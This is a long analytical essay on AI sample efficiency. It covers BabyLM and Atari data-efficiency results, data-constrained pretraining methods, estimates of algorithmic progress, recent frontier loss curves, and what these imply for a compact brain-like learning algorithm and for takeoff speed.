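The organisers made GPT-BERT the baseline for 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries beat that year's baselines in the 10-million-word contest and in a new contest that let models learn from a larger teacher model, but none did in the 100-million-word contest. GPT-BERT was still the baseline when Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced the next round in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*.

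The top systems in recent contests have been variations on familiar networks. The 2025 winners included a diffusion model, which fills in a passage over several rounds, and a mixture of experts, which sends each word through only part of the network. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the best system on language tasks in the 10-million-word contest changed which words it hid as training went on. A separate Chinese contest drew 18 teams in 2026, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the winners in all three categories read text in both directions, whereas most large language models read only from left to right.

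Curricula, which present easy material before hard material, were the most popular approach in 2025, as in earlier years, but the best results came from changes to the network or the training task. Knoche doubts that curricula explain human efficiency, because children learn most of what they know without a curriculum. So far, no entry that learned from images as well as text has beaten the organisers' baselines, though the design of that contest may be part of the reason.

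The scores also don't measure the important ability to learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Large language models can do this, but Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on this little text can't do it reliably. They cite research suggesting that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children learn from examples long before they have heard that many words. Wilcox and other organisers (2025) conclude from the first contest that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, but not yet in a way that resembles human learning.

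### Two hours of Atari

An agent in the Atari test starts each game with 100,000 steps to learn it. Researchers then convert its score to a human scale:

(agent's score − score from random play) ÷ (human score − score from random play)

A result of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a professional human player. For Breakout, *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores of 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, so an agent that scores 16.1 gets a result of 0.5.

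SimPLe, a model-based learning method from 2019, trained a world model to predict what would happen in a game and practised inside those predictions. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) retuned Rainbow, an older agent with no world model, to learn more from each step it had stored. The retuned Rainbow's median score was twice SimPLe's. The apparent benefit of a world model was smaller than the benefit of tuning the older method properly.

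| Agent | Date | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Early 2019 | 0.10 | – |
| Retuned Rainbow | Early 2020 | 0.20 | – |
| SPR | Mid-2020 | about 0.41 | about 0.71 |
| EfficientZero | Late 2021 | 1.16 | 1.90 |
| EfficientZero V2 | Early 2024 | 1.29 | 2.43 |

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) describes EfficientZero, the first agent to beat the human benchmark in both mean and median score after two hours of play. It learns a compact model of how the game changes after each action, then uses the model to search ahead before it moves. Its successor, described in *EfficientZero V2* (2024), samples possible actions and spends most of its search on the promising ones. It also re-evaluates old experience with its latest model, which can be more accurate than the earlier one. It outperformed the original with less search, so at least part of the gain didn't require more compute.

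The averages make these agents look more human than they are. EfficientZero V2 beat the human in 15 games and lost in 11. It scored about 23,000 in Demon Attack, where the human scored about 2,000. On the human scale, that is

(23,000 − 152) ÷ (1,971 − 152) = 12.6.

One game therefore accounts for a fifth of the total used to calculate the mean of 2.43. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, the agent scored 100 and the human scored nearly 70,000.

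Knoche finds nine games in which the human beats every deep-learning agent in the comparison. Most of them require long plans, thorough exploration or patience. People start out knowing roughly what a detective does, while the agent has to find each reward by chance. A commenter under Knoche's essay suggests that people also benefit from planning at several time scales. Someone can decide to "go to the shop" without choosing every step, but few artificial agents can use their world models this way.

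The Dreamer agents have learned a much wider range of tasks. DreamerV3 (2023) trained a policy on imagined sequences of events and used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Collecting diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of decisions, and DreamerV3 was the first system to learn it from scratch without human demonstrations. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to collect diamonds from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. Earlier systems had used 100 times as much data and done worse. Dreamer 4 also worked when only 100 of those hours included the players' key presses, because it learned most of how the world behaves from the video alone.

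However, world models don't make every task learnable from little data. Waymo and Tesla both train their cars in learned simulations, and Waymo's cars have driven billions of simulated miles, but neither company has a car that learns to drive in thirty hours, as a teenager does.

### More from the same text

Compute for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests how well a model can do with only 200 million tokens and as much compute as it can use.

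Repeating the text or enlarging the network eventually made results worse because the network memorised its training text. Kim and colleagues prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless training on the data offsets it. The best setting for their largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, results kept improving as the networks grew.

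They then trained several networks separately and combined their predictions (ensembling). The combination can do better than any single network when the networks make different mistakes. Suppose one network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5 in one sentence and 0.02 in another, while a second network does the reverse. Each has an average loss of 2.3. Averaging their probabilities gives the correct word 0.26 both times, which lowers the loss to 1.35.

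Kim and colleagues measure a method's data efficiency by how much more text their baseline would need to reach the same loss. Their best ensemble, which had five networks, matched what the baseline would achieve with 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that an unlimited number of networks, each of unlimited size, would raise this to 5.17 times.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens. In March 2026, Q Labs announced that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had learned as much from those tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. By June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) had raised the gain in data efficiency from tenfold to 12.9-fold.

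Mandal and colleagues get many networks from one training run. They repeatedly raise the learning rate, which moves the network away from its current solution, then lower it until the network settles into another, and save a copy. Each copy also learns from the previous copy's predictions. They then combine the copies, choosing how much weight to give each by testing the mixture on text that none of the copies trained on. Some of the most useful copies are mediocre on their own but correct the others' mistakes.

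These figures don't form a single series, because their baselines differ. Kim and colleagues had already tuned their baseline to make good use of repeated text, so their factor of 3.75 may be a larger advance than it seems next to the Slowrun's factor of 10.

In Mandal and colleagues' setup, one ordinary pass through the text gave a loss of 3.80, and their largest run, with 960 passes, reached 2.99. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 4.3 for an infinitely large network trained on the same number of tokens. The comparison is loose because the texts and tokens differ. But the law was derived mostly from networks that saw little repetition, so it probably underestimates what a network can learn from so little text.

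Even so, most of the gap in words remains. A 12.9-fold gain in data efficiency makes 100 million tokens as useful as about 1.3 billion, but the largest open training sets are still 31,000 times bigger than 1.3 billion tokens.

### What the savings cost

The 960 passes took at least

6 × (1.8 × 10⁹ parameters) × (10⁸ tokens) × 960 passes = 10²¹ operations.

That is more than Byrnes's lower estimate for an entire human childhood. The true figure is higher, because the network runs some of its layers five times on each pass. The Slowrun system needed 12.9 times less text than the standard model, but it processed 74 times as many tokens if the standard model reads its 1.3 billion tokens once.

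Not all the methods involve such a trade.

| Method | Did it need extra compute? |
|---|---|
| Replay and repeated passes | Yes, for every repetition |
| World models and planning | Yes, though EfficientZero V2 needed less search than its predecessor |
| Stronger regularisation, such as weight decay | Almost none in a single run, but finding the right strength takes many trial runs |
| Ensembles | Yes, both to train the networks and to run them |
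| Synthetic text written by the model itself | Yes, to train the writer and generate the text |
| GPT-BERT's mixed training task | None for the mixture itself |

Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, distinguish gains that need no extra compute from gains that do. They trained on 100 million tokens and worked out how weight decay should grow with the size of the network and the number of passes over the data. A network four times as large needs about 1.7 times as much weight decay. With 10¹⁹ operations, their recipe lowered the loss from 3.35 to 3.27 without extra compute. Getting it just below 3.20 took ten times the compute. Under the earlier recipe, more compute would have made the model worse.

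It's also possible to reduce the compute needed to run an ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight networks, then trained a single network on a mixture of that and the original text. The single network was an eighth of the size of the ensemble and kept 83 per cent of the improvement. More surprisingly, a network improved when it was trained on text generated by another of the same size, even though no outside data was added.

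In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model writes extra documents based on its own training texts. This gave up to about 60 per cent of the benefit of having 20 times as much original text, measured by accuracy on questions. Training first on simple grid patterns reduced both the data and the compute needed, but Knoche expects researchers to find fewer such methods as they use up the easy ones.

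### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes accepts that these methods are useful to an engineer with plenty of compute and little data. But when he compares people with machines, he counts imagined practice as well as real practice, as he does with AlphaZero.

His way of counting changes the Slowrun result, because the system used less fresh text than the standard model but needed far more practice. Its 960 passes amount to 96 billion tokens of practice. A child would have to rehearse about 480 tokens every waking second to match that by the age of twelve.

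The best reply is that brains rehearse too. Knoche thinks the brain probably uses some form of model-based learning, and points to replay in the hippocampus. If so, counting only sensory input understates human practice too, but nobody in the exchange gives a measurement of how much.

BabyLM's 2024 contest showed that entries with more training compute tended to do better, often by going over the text many times. Since 2025, the organisers have limited total exposure to about ten passes over the text. Choshen and colleagues accept that remembering something might act like hearing it again, but they think hundreds of repetitions are unrealistic for a child. They did not cap compute itself, partly because they doubt that any entry uses more than a child's brain does.

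The right way to count data depends on the purpose. A laboratory that is running out of text should count only fresh data. For judging whether a machine has an algorithm as good as the brain's, Byrnes is right that rehearsal has to count too. But it has to be counted for both machines and humans, and the amount of human rehearsal is unknown.

### From 1 per cent to 70 in eight months

The sharpest recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a test that doesn't cap training data. This third edition of the ARC puzzles puts the player in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results Zvi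 Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, published the same month, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup.

The adapted setup raised the same model's score by 30 points, so a good part of the final result came from how the model could take the test. But 70 per cent on the standard setup is still a very large change.

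These models' quick learning is very weak evidence for either account of the brain. They had trained on an immense amount of text and practice problems before they saw the first puzzle. On the evolved-priors account, that training substituted for what people are born with and so made quick learning possible. On the compact-algorithm account, the brain's method would need far less training, but a huge model could still learn quickly without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one.

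The result does count against the stronger claim that networks trained by gradient descent can't learn unfamiliar rules quickly, no matter how much training they have had. It also suggests that priors good enough for these puzzles don't require repeating evolution. We would learn much more about the learning algorithm from a sudden gain in scores by small networks that start from random weights, like the Hierarchical and Tiny Recursive models.

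### How to measure a jump

To find out whether a new score is a jump, we can fit a trend to the earlier scores, extend it to the new date and see how far the new score is above it. Dividing by the old rate of progress converts the difference into time:

years ahead = (new score − score predicted by the trend) ÷ old gain per year

EfficientZero is a good candidate for a sudden gain. The median rose from 0.10 for SimPLe in March 2019 to about 0.41 for SPR in July 2020, a gain of 0.31 in sixteen months. (SPR's figure comes from the 2021 paper, which reports that EfficientZero's median was 180 per cent better than SPR's, and 1.16 ÷ 2.8 = 0.41.) At that rate, the median would have reached about 0.73 sixteen months later, in November 2021. EfficientZero got 1.16, which is 0.43 above the trend, or 22 months of progress at the earlier rate.

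But perhaps scores improve by a constant factor rather than a constant amount. The median score quadrupled between SimPLe and SPR, and another quadrupling would have raised it to about 1.7. EfficientZero fell short of that, so on this view there was no jump.

Retuned Rainbow was a better measure than SimPLe of what existing methods could do in 2019, because it needed no new invention. Starting the trend from Rainbow's 0.20 makes the earlier progress look slower and EfficientZero's gain look more sudden.

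| Start of the trend | If progress adds | If progress multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 22 months ahead | 4 months behind |
| Retuned Rainbow | 41 months ahead | 7 months ahead |

A trend drawn through two points can't support a confident conclusion. EfficientZero was at most a jump of about three years' progress, and faster progress didn't follow, since the median rose by only another 11 per cent over the next 28 months. A convincing jump would be large on either scale and well outside the usual scatter of results. Researchers should also choose the scale and the baseline before they see the new score.

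Steady progress can look sudden when it is scored as a percentage. Scores can't fall below 0 or rise above 100, so they tend to rise slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. Suppose a model's odds of success double every month, starting from a score of 1 per cent. Its score will be 14 per cent after four months, 39 after six and 72 after eight. That is nearly the whole rise on ARC-AGI-3, with no break in the underlying trend.

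On the previous edition, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent by November 2026. The odds doubled about nine and a half times in those 18 months. On ARC-AGI-3 they doubled at least about eight times in eight months, roughly twice as fast. Progress did accelerate, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

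Changes in the rules can also create or hide jumps. BabyLM has added tests and begun limiting repetition, so its averages from different years aren't comparable. Atari researchers haven't always scored agents the same way. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) left three agents out of some of its trends because it was unclear whether they had begun each game with idle moves, as the others had.

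Sudden gains can also come from sudden attention to a problem. Q Labs reached its tenfold saving within a few weeks, but ensembles and weight decay are old techniques. Baron and colleagues explain that they mattered when datasets were small and became less important once text was plentiful. In the first weeks of a new competition, entrants can pick up years of neglected improvements. The saving then grew from 10 to 12.9 times over the next three months, which is still quick but looks more like ordinary refinement.

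### What a smooth record can't rule out

Apart from EfficientZero, the gains in these histories came mostly from combining known methods and tuning them better. We would expect this if the brain's efficiency comes from evolved priors, or from twenty separate innovations that engineers are finding one by one.

We would also expect steady gains if a compact algorithm exists but nobody has found it. Everyone who contributed to these records was improving ordinary networks, so the scores show how fast ordinary networks improve and can't tell us how well such an algorithm would learn from limited data.

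Steady gains are some evidence against a compact algorithm, because if one existed, somebody might have found it by now and caused a sudden jump in scores. But the failure of small laboratories to build a system that learns from so little data is the same evidence, so treating the two as separate would count it twice.

A large, confirmed jump would be much more informative, provided that the system started from random weights and didn't simply use more compute. The jump should also appear on more than one test, since a general learning algorithm ought to improve scores on both Atari and grammar tests. GPT-BERT's mixed training task has no obvious use in Atari, and EfficientZero's search doesn't help a model judge grammar.

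## What the efficiency gains in language models were made of

Scores on fixed-data tests go back only to 2019. Language models have a longer history, and researchers have studied their efficiency gains more closely than any others in machine learning. If one idea produced most of those gains, another might greatly improve learning from little data. If the gains came from many refinements, or from better text, the brain's efficiency may have a similar origin.

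Most of these studies measure compute efficiency, and bear on sample efficiency only indirectly. A change that halves the size of the network needed, with the same training text, doubles compute efficiency but saves no data. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In 2020 a team at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger networks. Hoffmann's group showed in 2022 that developers should increase network size and text in equal proportion, an approach now called Chinchilla scaling. This saves compute by training a smaller network on more text, so it lowers sample efficiency, which is the measure that matters in a comparison with children.

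### One large idea and several small ones

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, from hundreds of published models, that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They used ablation, which means undoing one improvement to see how much it contributed. They replaced one component of a small modern transformer with an older version, retrained the network and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

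No single component made much difference. Newer ways of marking each word's position helped a little, and the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered. Better optimisers, which decide how far to move each weight, helped more, but by less than a factor of two.

The oldest system in the comparison was the LSTM, the leading language network before 2017. It reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, whereas a transformer can compare all the words in a passage at once. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, takes this to mean that each generation's components work well together, so a single old part does more harm in a modern network than in a network of its own generation.

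Including other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, better text and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a gap of almost 300-fold.

Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a higher loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolated both trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable training run in 2023.

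| Change | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times |
| All the smaller changes | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

Because the factors multiply, the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the total and Chinchilla scaling for most of the rest. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Better data, or many small inventions that nobody tested, may explain the gap.

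The figure of 352 is much less certain than the ablations. In a later essay for Epoch AI, Ho broadly accepts the argument but points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figure is right only if the trend holds over another five orders of magnitude. If the advantage grows as a power of compute, an error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the result about threefold over that range. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, which might have done better with the same effort.

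### How a single invention can look like steady progress

The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its benefit grows with training compute. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one when it first appears, and its advantage doubles whenever compute rises 16-fold. If developers adopt it, invent nothing else, and quadruple their compute every year, its advantage will double every two years.

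| Year | Compute used | Compute the old design would need | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 times |
| 2 | 16 | 320 | 20 times |
| 4 | 256 | 10,240 | 40 times |
| 6 | 4,096 | 327,680 | 80 times |

Algorithmic efficiency improves by 41 per cent a year when measured against the old design, even though nobody has had a new idea since year 0, but it doesn't improve at all when measured against the new design. A small group that still has only its original unit of compute gets the same tenfold saving in year 6 as it did at the start.

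Gundlach and colleagues give a more realistic case. A series of ever-larger transformers with mixtures of experts appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain when compared with ordinary transformers, because the mixture improves efficiency by the same factor of two at every size.

This helps with a puzzle that Ho raises for Epoch AI. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look nearly different enough to explain such a large gain. Scale could explain part of the discrepancy, and Ho thinks better data explains much of the rest.

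But the distortion is smaller when the baseline is recent. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suspects that AI companies compare each new model with their methods from the year before. In his invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match that model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. If the company used the 2026 methods with its 2025 budget of 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result. The new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale, so most of the progress would have happened without extra compute. Davidson asks companies to publish the real figures.

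### Better text

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effect of data, which Gundlach's group had not. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for training a language model and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two, so they could pair a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, or the reverse. They couldn't compare the models' losses, because each model had learned from different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

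With 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. These effects were largely independent, and together they reduced it by a factor of 44 over six years, or about 1.9 per year. Text accounted for roughly two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Later collections came from the whole web, filtered by classifiers trained to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. This comes closer to sample efficiency than the ablations do, since a model learns more from each token. But the improvement is in the training text, so the same network would be no better at learning from a child's conversations.

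The result may also depend on size. Patel and Han suggest that small networks benefit most from carefully selected data because they have little room for anything useless, while a very large network can absorb almost everything. They also think newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, where older recipes tended to break down. A test at 10¹⁹ operations does not measure that benefit. Every recipe they tried was for a transformer, so the comparison also leaves out the largest item in Gundlach's table.

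They also mention a fact that affects the comparison with children: leading developers train their networks on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla scaling recommends, because a smaller network is cheaper to run afterwards. For example, a network of 20 billion parameters might learn from 40 trillion tokens, about 100 times the recommended amount. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a network ten times the size could reach the same loss with about 0.8 trillion tokens and a fifth of the training compute. The law is least reliable for networks trained on so much text for their size, so the fiftyfold saving in text is only a rough figure. Still, a good part of the gap between a child's words and a model's tokens may reflect a choice to use plentiful text instead of expensive hardware. Even the larger network would need about 8,000 times as many words as a twelve-year-old has heard.

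It is often hard to tell whether an improvement came from the data or the algorithm. A commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two families of models from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter credits unpublished know-how. Byrnes replies that Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as much material from books, but neither of them can show which explanation is right.

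### Two ways of rebuilding GPT-2

In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, entrants compete to train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100s. The text is fixed, so none of the gains can come from better data. The number of operations needed has fallen about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2, or roughly thirtyfold in seven years. Most records improved modestly on the previous one, and changes to the network's design contributed the most. The savings are about as large in a version with 1.5 billion parameters as in the standard one with 124 million.

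Many small ideas can therefore add up to more than Gundlach's ablations suggest. Those ablations stop in 2023, and a commenter under Byrnes's essay lists about fifteen techniques missing from them. The commenter estimates that one of them, the optimiser Muon, saves about a factor of two by itself. But speedrun entrants tune everything for one network, one text and one target, and Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work at larger scale.

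Training Karpathy's nanochat to match the largest GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests costs about $73. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the original in 2019. Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown of this 600-fold fall in cost.

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithm | 5 |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 |
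| Better text | 8 |

Nobody has measured these four factors separately. Byrnes chose them to check that his view of the history could account for the total, and says he didn't examine the details. His factor of 5 for the algorithm is only a sixth of the speedrun's gain, though nanochat has to do well on a range of tests rather than reach a single target number, as a speedrun entry does.

Some of the 8 probably comes from how OpenAI used its text. OpenAI seems to have trained on its roughly 9 billion tokens about ten times. Karpathy later matched the largest GPT-2 on one test by training once on just under 30 billion tokens of educational web pages. Total training tokens fell more than threefold, but the number of distinct tokens roughly tripled. As with the Slowrun, whether this is better sample efficiency depends on whether repeated text is counted.

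Byrnes thinks that improvements to the learning algorithm have raised efficiency by at most about a factor of 10 since the transformer, or 30 per cent a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, finds that the larger cluster manages only 40 per cent, and rewrites its software to get back to 60. The rewrite could be counted as a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement, even though it only restores the efficiency the company lost by growing. Such gains are also limited, because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip's capacity. Byrnes points out that he has no experience of training language models, while Amodei has a great deal.

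### The break in 2026

These estimates mostly concern public methods and small networks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures for frontier models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code, which the models had not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. A loss of 0.91 means that the correct token typically got a probability of 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 per cent.

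*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped steeply.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

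Standard scaling laws predict that progress should slow down unless compute grows faster or something else improves. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that further training could still remove. If that loss starts at 0.9, the first tenfold increase removes 0.3, the second 0.2 and the third about 0.13.

OpenAI's researchers may have begun making discoveries faster, perhaps with help from AI. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes a more mundane explanation and criticises METR's report for omitting it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then the company also had far more computing power than its previous base models had used, so it could follow Spud with larger runs within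 five or six months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation.

The long-run average fits gw's account fairly well. Loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years from GPT-4 in March 2023 to about September 2026, when it reached 0.76. That is roughly 0.04 a year, twice the rate of the flat period and about a quarter of the recent rate, as we would expect if delayed progress had arrived all at once. The average doesn't rule out a real acceleration, because even a steady 0.04 a year would be surprising if compute had grown slowly.

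OpenAI's chart can't settle this because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like the same losses plotted against training compute, and notes that some of the gain may come from working out how much code to include in the training text. That would matter a great deal for a test made of code. Toby Ord fears that the break is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but reports that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens. If the newer tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, and the change could have hidden real progress after GPT-4.

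Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, in an article by its chief science officer (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). It also shows loss falling over time. The two companies use different test data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, describes no break in Anthropic's curve in 2026, so for now the evidence for a sudden acceleration comes from only one company.

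Kaplan also stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability. Loss therefore misses much of what has made recent models better.

Faisal also reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, under five times what GPT-4 took in 2022. Most of the improvement since then must have come from better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning, but nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributed.

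### Reading the history as a guide to brains

Byrnes is interested in this history because of an older argument about AI takeoff. On one view, which he associates with Paul Christiano, once people start using a machine-learning method, they soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. On the other, every method leaves room for a huge number of improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

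Byrnes thinks language models support the first view, because their efficiency gains consisted of one big idea, one belated correction and then perhaps a factor of 10 over eight years. If a brain-like algorithm followed the same course, its first working version would soon become nearly as efficient as possible. Takeoff would be sharp, because there would be no long period in which the algorithm worked badly and the world could get used to it. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence.

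The size of the leftover gain matters less to this argument than it might seem. Suppose the first version of Byrnes's algorithm were thirty times less efficient than the best one, a gap similar to the speedrun's. Training that would have taken ten weeks on a gaming card would then take almost six years, too long for a hobbyist, but ten H100s would still finish it in three weeks.

A more serious difficulty is that the history covers only what happened after the big idea arrived. It mildly supports the compact-algorithm account by showing that one short invention can outweigh everything else, but it doesn't show that another such invention exists. Byrnes adds that the algorithm he expects would need neither large collections of text nor much compute, so people could test and refine it even faster than they did transformers. Both points follow from the compact-algorithm account, so they can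 make a sharp takeoff more likely if the account is true, but they can't support the account itself.

Progress since 2023 is also some evidence against a ceiling, because developers have kept making large improvements with only modestly more compute. Byrnes can reply that these improvements came from data and reinforcement learning, which he counts separately, and the published figures don't rule that out.

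Someone who favours evolved priors could also find support in this history. Text was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiment, and good text might do for a network what inborn structure does for an animal. The inborn rewards Marblestone describes would select experiences much as a filter selects web pages. But engineers built these filters in a few years by training classifiers and checking which pages helped, which suggests that at least some useful priors can be recreated without a vast search. Distillation is a better example of a prior that takes a lot of compute to produce. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training compute, but the larger model had to be trained first.

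The importance of scale is equally ambiguous. A commenter under Byrnes's essay reads Gundlach's results as a sign that improvements in software alone will reach a limit, which would slow takeoff until the world built much more hardware. Gundlach and colleagues add that scale-dependent inventions look unimpressive in small experiments, so groups without much compute may overlook them. If the brain's algorithm were like that, a small laboratory could have it without realising.

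"Small", however, refers to different scales in the two cases. Gundlach's largest runs used around 10¹⁸ operations. A human childhood takes 6 × 10²⁰ by Byrnes's lower estimate, hundreds of times more, and ten H100s at full speed could perform that many in under a day. If Byrnes's estimate of the brain's computation is right, a small laboratory could still observe an advantage that appeared only at the scale of a childhood.

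## How much each signal would prove, and how early it would come

A laboratory that observed such an advantage would have strong evidence for a compact algorithm but perhaps very little time to act on it. Other signals would probably come earlier but be weaker evidence.

A signal's value depends on its lead time as well as its likelihood ratio. Lead time is the interval between an observation becoming known and the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people do in almost every field.

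### Four signals side by side

The table covers the next ten years. The percentages and lead times are guesses for illustration, since nobody has a way to measure them.

| Signal | Chance if the algorithm is compact | Chance if the priors are costly | Likely false alarms | Who would see it first | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small laboratory matches large ones on little compute | 30% | 1.5% | Hidden help from a larger model; a huge search left out of the budget | The laboratory, and perhaps its investors | None to about two years |
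| A rule from the cortex passes the strong test | 15% | 1% | Tasks that happen to suit the rule; evolved structure hidden in the rewards | The researchers who run the test | Months to a few years |
| A generic network matches a newborn animal on equal experience | 30% | 20% | Labels or extra viewing that the animal never had | University laboratories, which usually publish | Unknown, probably many years |
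| A confirmed jump on fixed-data tests | 40% | 10% | Extra compute; old techniques that nobody had tried on the test | Contest entrants and organisers | Perhaps one to five years |

Dividing the two chances gives likelihood ratios of 20 for the small laboratory, 15 for the cortical rule, 1.5 for the newborn comparison and 4 for the jump.

A qualifying result from a small laboratory had a ratio of 30 because its chance was 30 per cent if the algorithm is compact and 1 per cent if the priors are costly. The lower figure of 20 assumes an extra half a percentage point of chance, under either account, that a result passes every check and is still wrong (30.5 ÷ 1.5). If careless checking raised that extra chance to 3 points, the ratio would fall to about 8 (33 ÷ 4). Errors matter this much because a genuine result is so unlikely if the priors are costly.

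A cortical rule that passed the strong test, by letting a network with near-random wiring learn as an animal does, would be almost as convincing as the small laboratory's result. It might not give much more warning, because the researchers would already have a working learner. If evolution got from simpler brains to human ones mostly by making them bigger, engineers could get from that learner to a human-level one by buying more chips.

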